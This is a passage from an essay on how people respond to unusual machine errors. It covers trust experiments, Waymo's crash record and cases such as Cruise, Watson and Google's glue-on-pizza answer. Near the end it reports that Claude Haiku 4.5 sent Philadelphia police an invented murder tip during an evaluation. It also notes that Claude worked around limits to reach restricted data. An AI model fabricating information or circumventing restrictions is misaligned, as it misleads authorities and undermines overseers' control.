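This isn't strong evidence that strangeness doesn't reduce trust. The researchers planned the study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, and two additional errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3. An easy error could therefore have lowered bids as much as an extra error or two without the study detecting it. Bids may also be insensitive to the kind of error, since they responded only weakly to the number of errors. When the tool's success rate fell from 90 to 50 per cent, its expected winnings per diagram fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6.

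Two other results suggested an effect. Participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be fell more after easy errors than after hard ones. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid less than those who saw five hard ones. The researchers hadn't planned this second comparison, but the difference was still statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

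Averaging the bids may also have hidden a sensible reaction. The new diagrams ranged from simple to complex. Someone who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for complex ones, and someone who had learned the opposite should have done the reverse. Their average bids could then be the same even though both had noticed which diagrams the tool got wrong.

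Anthis and colleagues propose that people's reliance on a machine depends on two things that earlier work had not separated. *Alignment* is how well the machine's pattern of successes and failures matches what users expected beforehand. *Clarity* is how sure users are that they know the pattern. A calculator's abilities are very different from a person's, since it excels at arithmetic and can do nothing else, but people know this and willingly use one. Alignment helps users reach clarity sooner because they have less to learn, but they can also reach it through experience or because the pattern is obvious.

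In the diagram experiment, the pattern was about equally obvious in both groups. All the failures were at one end of the scale, the diagrams appeared roughly in order of complexity, and participants saw a summary of the results before they bid. The parents who tried Dewey had much less information from which to identify a pattern.

| | Diagram tool | Parenting chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What participants saw | 10 attempts and a summary | 3 good answers and 2 useless ones |
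| What made an error strange | the diagram was simple | a reasonable person would not misread the question that way |
| Could they learn where it failed? | yes, from the complexity | hardly |
| Main measure | bids of up to 50 cents | trust and choice of the chatbot |

The strange errors also differed in how strange they were. Failing to connect three boxes is disappointing, but a parent who asks about car seats and gets a response about baby food may wonder what the program is doing. So the two results don't contradict each other. People may tolerate strange errors when they know where to expect them, and lose confidence when they could happen anywhere, which is close to what Schneier and Sanders fear about machine errors.

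Clarity can't be the whole explanation, though. The aid in Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson's first experiment also erred in a simple pattern, missing only easy targets or only difficult ones, yet people still distrusted it on the wrong trials. Perhaps they never worked out the pattern. The researchers suggest telling operators exactly where an aid tends to fail, so they can judge when it is more accurate than they are.

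A better test would vary how predictable the errors are separately from whether they occur on easy diagrams. Anthis and colleagues suggest making some errors hard to predict, for example by having the tool fail at random or whenever a label contains an unusual character. They expect people to bid less for an unpredictable tool, and they expect predictability to affect bids more than whether the errors are on easy diagrams. If they are right, a company could keep its users' trust by explaining a program's odd failures, even if it can't remove them.

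### Whether a person would lose as much

In all of these comparisons, strange errors reduce trust in a machine at least as much as ordinary ones do. The comparisons don't show whether people forgive strange errors more readily in each other than in machines. To test that, an experimenter would have to attribute the same strange error to a person and to a machine, and the mathematics experiment comes closest to doing so.

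Its results, if anything, suggest the opposite. Predictions about a person depended about twice as strongly on how hard a question was for humans (0.65) as predictions about ChatGPT did (0.32). After a failure, the extra penalty for an easy question was also about twice as large for a person, though that difference could be due to chance. A person who fails a sum that nearly everyone can do may therefore lose at least as much trust as a machine that fails it.

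The gap in slopes may mostly reflect how good people think machines are at mathematics. Participants gave ChatGPT an average 80 per cent chance of success and a person 64 per cent. No prediction can exceed 100 per cent, so high predictions have less room to vary. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the tenth of participants with the highest expectations of people, the slope for people fell to 0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT. Kelly and colleagues found similar optimism about AI. Before getting any feedback, people expected an AI to answer 3 more of 12 trivia questions correctly than they would themselves, but another person to answer only 0.8 more. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from one kind of question to another.

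So people may well react to strange errors in much the same way whether a person or a machine makes them. Machines would still lose more trust in practice if more of their errors are strange. This would be separate from the effect in the same-error experiments, where people stopped relying on a computer adviser sooner than on a person who had given identical advice. Both effects could reduce trust in a machine, but we don't know how much each contributes, because none of these studies compared a person who makes ordinary errors with a machine that makes the same number of strange ones.

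Projection can also lead people to misjudge a person whose errors are unusual. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of someone speaking a foreign language, whose basic grammatical mistakes a listener may take as a sign of poor education. A native speaker who made the same mistakes might have had little schooling. But an engineer who has just moved abroad may make mistakes that a native five-year-old wouldn't, and that is no reason to doubt her calculations.

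## How the public has received machine failures

In an experiment, the researchers decide how often the machine errs, and participants usually see most of its record. Outside the laboratory, people mostly hear about a machine's errors from the news or friends, and hear little about its successes. We can tell whether their reaction is out of proportion only if someone has also measured the error rate, as several groups have for driverless taxis.

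### Waymo's crash record

Most figures on Waymo's taxis come from Waymo. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, published an outside check, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It compared about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places and years. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

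Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare, mainly because companies and drivers report different things. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies had to report even a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Drivers don't have to report small crashes, and many don't report bigger ones either. The researchers therefore read 736 reports from all the driverless car companies and counted only crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. For example, they counted a crash if an airbag had gone off, but not if someone complained of pain and then left. Only 22 per cent of the crashes met this standard.

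Some of these judgements may be wrong, but only very large errors would reverse the result. Waymo had 64 crashes, and at the human rate it would have had about 203. To close that gap, the researchers would have had to wrongly set aside about 139 Waymo crashes as too minor. They set aside about 577 reports in all, and many of those came from other companies or from cars with a human supervisor. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is still probably between 60 and 76 per cent. The human figure is also probably too low, because it leaves out crashes that people should have reported and didn't.

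The reduction varied a lot between cities. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes to count, it was 4 per cent higher.

The reduction also varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40 per cent less often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that a type of crash that falls by more than the total makes up a smaller share of the crashes that remain. By the same arithmetic, getting hit from behind makes up nearly twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' (0.60 / 0.32), and hitting the car ahead less than a third as large a share (0.09 / 0.32). So the cars' error pattern differs from people's,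 mostly in a way that should reassure passengers, since the driver behind is usually at fault, though sudden braking by the taxi could still contribute to some rear-end crashes.

Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims, which depend less on whether someone calls the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results. Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed study of crash types, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* lists its main findings. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the company's latest figures.

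| Comparison | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo against human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS | about 50 million | 68% fewer crashes worth reporting, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| Waymo's peer-reviewed study | 56.7 million | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries |
| Waymo, September 2026 | 271 million | 82% fewer injury crashes |

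In the insurance study, Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than recent models with modern driver assistance. This comparison addresses the common objection that Waymo's new cars have an unfair advantage over the old ones many people drive. Another objection concerns the type of road. Waymo compares its cars with people driving on surface streets, so a fleet that also used motorways would need a different benchmark, because motorways have fewer crashes per mile.

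Slotkin's figure of 94 per cent fewer serious crashes matches Waymo's own count, which is based on a small number of crashes. Up to March 2026, Waymo counted 47 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, or about 3 where we would expect 50. Two more crashes would have lowered the figure to 90 per cent.

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. IIHS largely agrees. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate rates for its competitors, and researchers can't keep reading every report by hand as fleets grow. These are reasons to collect better data and to be wary of newcomers, but they do little to weaken the finding about Waymo.

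### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost its California permits over a single crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, and fled. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software classified the crash as a side impact and responded by pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath the car. She survived with serious injuries.

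Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and checked before driving on. The crash was therefore severe as well as strange. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The department said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Its lawyers later blamed a poor internet connection, but also found that staff had not pointed out the dragging. The chief executive resigned within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis a year later.

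The department learned of the dragging and the missing disclosure at about the same time, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered more. But Waymo kept its permits, even though its taxis used the same streets and would have seemed just as alien to anyone alarmed by the crash. Cruise's conduct therefore probably determined how severe the punishment was, though the missing video would hardly have mattered if the crash had been minor.

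### A cat and some school buses

On 27 October 2025, a Waymo taxi in San Francisco killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a corner shop. Neighbours built a shrine, and Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's governing board, proposed letting each county's voters decide whether to allow driverless cars. Human drivers often kill cats too, but politicians don't respond by proposing a vote on whether to allow human driving.

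Few public cases come closer than KitKat's to comparing the same error by a machine and a human, and the reaction was clearly stronger than a human driver would have faced. But KitKat was a well-known cat, and some residents already disliked the taxis. Surveillance footage also showed the cat near the stopped car for several seconds while a woman tried to coax it away. A human driver might have noticed her, or she could have knocked on the window. The absence of a driver and the neighbourhood's affection for the cat probably explain more of the response than the severity of the harm or the company's conduct, which explain little of it.

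Waymo's cars have also driven past stopped school buses that were flashing their red lights. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), schools in Austin documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta 6. In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a pupil was crossing the road. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 and said it had finished updating the software on 17 November. In November 2026, the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was finished.

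Passing a stopped school bus is a human-like error. School transport officials estimate that American drivers do it illegally tens of millions of times a year. Stopping for the bus and then driving on past a crossing child is odder, since a person who had stopped would usually know why. The regulator seems to have responded more to the danger to children and doubts about the repair than to the oddness of the error. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* notes that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so the harm was potential rather than actual.

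It is also hard to tell how badly the repair failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is hidden and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If, hypothetically, there were 30 incidents in the three months before the update and 40 in the nine months after it, most would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to about 4. Because Waymo's mileage is growing, the improvement per mile would be larger still. Even so, the incidents after the update show that one update does not always correct a shared fault in every car.

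### Watson's answer about Toronto

In February 2011, IBM's question-answering system Watson played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against two of its most successful champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. The final clue of the first game, in the category "U.S. Cities", described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. Both men correctly answered Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto, a Canadian city.

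Watson collected possible answers from a large body of text, ran many separate tests on each and combined the results into a confidence score. It had learned from old games how much to weight each test. Headings on *Jeopardy!* are often puns or only loosely related to the answers, so Watson had learned to give them little weight, and the clue itself did not include the fact that the city was American. David Ferrucci, who led the project, added that there are American towns called Toronto, and that the Canadian city has a baseball team in the American League. A rule that worked well over thousands of clues therefore led Watson to answer "Toronto", which an American contestant would be very unlikely to give.

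Watson's confidence in Toronto was only about 14 per cent. It would not have buzzed in at that level in the ordinary rounds, but every contestant has to answer the final clue. It marked the answer as doubtful with five question marks and had bet only $947 of its $36,681. Watson went on to win with $77,147, more than three times Jennings's total.

People made fun of Watson's answer because it was strange. It did no harm, and IBM explained it openly, so neither the severity of the error nor IBM's conduct can account for the jokes. But the jokes are poor evidence that people lost trust in Watson. Within about two years, the cancer hospital Memorial Sloan Kettering was working with IBM to adapt it for medicine. The hospital may have been too trusting, since winning a quiz is weak evidence of medical skill, but we wouldn't expect people to treat a discredited machine this way.

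### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results across the United States. When someone asked how to stop cheese sliding off pizza, the summary recommended adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. The source was a joke a Reddit user had posted eleven years earlier.

AI Overviews finds web pages and uses a language model to summarise them. Discussion forums often contain good practical advice, but the system treated a forum joke about adding glue to food as a serious tip. The summary reproduced its source quite faithfully, so the mistake was not an invented fact. A person could also repeat a joke as advice, but few adults would repeat this one. The model would probably have answered correctly if asked whether glue is food. Similarly, other models could say what a car wash is for but still recommended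 walking to one to get a car washed.

The advice to put glue on pizza could have done a little harm, but nearly everyone could see it was absurd. One journalist did bake and eat a glue pizza, but deliberately, for an article. Here too, people ridiculed the advice because it was strange, though Google gave them a further reason to complain by putting the summaries above ordinary results.

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, replied that many of the other answers being shared were faked screenshots, and that Google had restricted its use of satire and forum posts. She also said that summaries violated the company's content policies on fewer than one in seven million searches that displayed them. That rate covers policy violations rather than wrong answers, so we can't use it to tell whether the public overreacted.

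### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its developer, Anthropic, had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described a murder and had a form for tips. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reproduces the tip, which began "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page included no such description.

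Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Filling in a form is a natural example task for a page that has one. Almost any human tester would have realised that this form was different, without needing a rule about murder inquiries. People who send false tips usually want to make mischief, claim a reward or hurt someone, so a tester who sent one just to complete an exercise would worry an employer in a different way.

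The tip did no known harm. The police website marked it as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes the tip alongside other cases, including ones in which Claude exploited a software flaw or worked around a limit to reach restricted data, and says all of them had minimal real-world effects. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence explains the restricted-data cases better than the tip, because nothing had blocked Claude when it filled in the form.

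The police thought it serious that an AI system had presented invented information as if it came from a person who knew something about a murder, and pointed out that such cases involve grieving families. They also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic took about 72 days to discover the tip, on 28 September, and another 9 to tell the police, on 7 October. Most of the delay was therefore due to a failure of monitoring rather than reluctance to report it. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

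Some coverage blurred the difference between the model's error and the company's delay. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) opens by saying that the department called the blunder "unacceptable", and compares the model to an unscrupulous prankster. The police statement, quoted further down, applies that word to the delay. A reader who stopped after the opening would learn that the police were angry about the model's error, but might miss their complaint that the company hadn't been watching the model.

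The case is also hard to reconcile with Hidalgo and colleagues' finding that people judge machines mainly by the harm they do, which suggests that a harmless tip should have drawn little criticism. The police may have been thinking of the harm the next tip might do, or judging Anthropic's care and promptness as they would any other organisation's. Their statement supports both explanations.

### Why strange errors spread

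Three explanations seem plausible, and researchers have tested parts of them. One is that strange errors are new to the people who hear about them. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter. False stories spread further and faster than true ones, differed more from what users had recently seen, and drew more replies expressing surprise. The study did not examine machine errors, but if novelty makes people share news, it probably also makes them share reports of strange machine errors, such as a pizza recipe that includes glue. Novelty wears off, so a second such recipe would presumably attract less attention than the first.

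Another explanation is that the errors are funny. Berger and Milkman (2012) found in *What Makes Online Content Viral?* that *New York Times* readers were more likely to email articles that stirred strong feelings such as awe, anger or anxiety. In one of their experiments, people were also more willing to share an amusing version of a story than a duller one. People who fear that machines will take their jobs, or who are tired of hearing how clever machines are, may especially enjoy laughing at them, but this is conjecture.

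The last explanation is selection, which does not require people to feel differently about machines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot makes 100,000 mistakes a day and 100 of them are bizarre. If users publicise one in ten bizarre mistakes but only one in 100,000 ordinary ones, the public will see about ten bizarre mistakes and one ordinary one each day. Even if nobody exaggerates, more than 90 per cent of the mistakes people hear about will be bizarre, although only 0.1 per cent of all the mistakes are. If the chatbot's error rate halves while its use doubles, the public will see just as many mistakes as before.

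Different rates of sharing would certainly skew which errors the public sees, but nobody seems to have measured those rates for machine errors. IIHS has measured a similar effect for driverless cars. Of the 736 crashes it examined, 78 per cent were too minor for a typical person to report. Comparing companies' raw reports with police records of human crashes would therefore make the cars look several times worse than they are. Even Waymo's own figure of 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82 per cent, implies that about 185 injury crashes still happened, and each of them could become a news story.

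To test whether journalists give a machine's failure more attention than a person's equally harmful one, researchers could match driverless crashes with human ones by city, date and injuries, and count the articles about each. There seems to be no published study of this kind. In the Cruise case, the human driver who hit the woman first and fled received far less attention than the taxi, but we can't estimate the usual difference from a single case chosen because it became famous.

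### Wide use despite the errors

Outside the laboratory, publicised errors have generally not driven users away from machines as readily as Prahl and Van Swol's students abandoned their computer adviser. According to eWeek, Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, a period that included the Cruise crash and the months of bad publicity after it. By early 2026, after the death of KitKat and the first reports about school buses, Waymo's taxis were driving over 4 million miles a week. In October, Claims Journal carried reports that the company planned to increase its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars.

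This growth doesn't show that the public as a whole forgives machines. Rides could rise even if many people refused to get in, because Waymo is adding cars and entering new cities. Its passengers have chosen to try it, and most have an uneventful trip, which gives them better evidence than a news story about a crash. The growth also fits the surveys in which people demanded that self-driving cars be much safer than the average driver, because Waymo's cars are much safer.

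Google's AI Overviews reached more than a billion monthly users within a year of the glue recipe. Using them is weaker evidence of trust than riding in a driverless taxi, because Google shows the summaries whether or not people want them, and people can read one without acting on it. A taxi passenger has at least decided to rely on the machine for the journey.

The experiments and the growth in use may conflict less than they seem to. Students who dropped the computer adviser had just seen its advice fail, and could easily rely on their own forecasts instead. Waymo passengers who read about KitKat have seen no failure on their own trips, and their alternative may be a longer wait or a more expensive ride. People can disapprove of an error and still use the machine that made it. A better test would compare how soon passengers book again after their driverless taxi does something odd, such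 as driving round the same block four times, and after a human driver gets lost.
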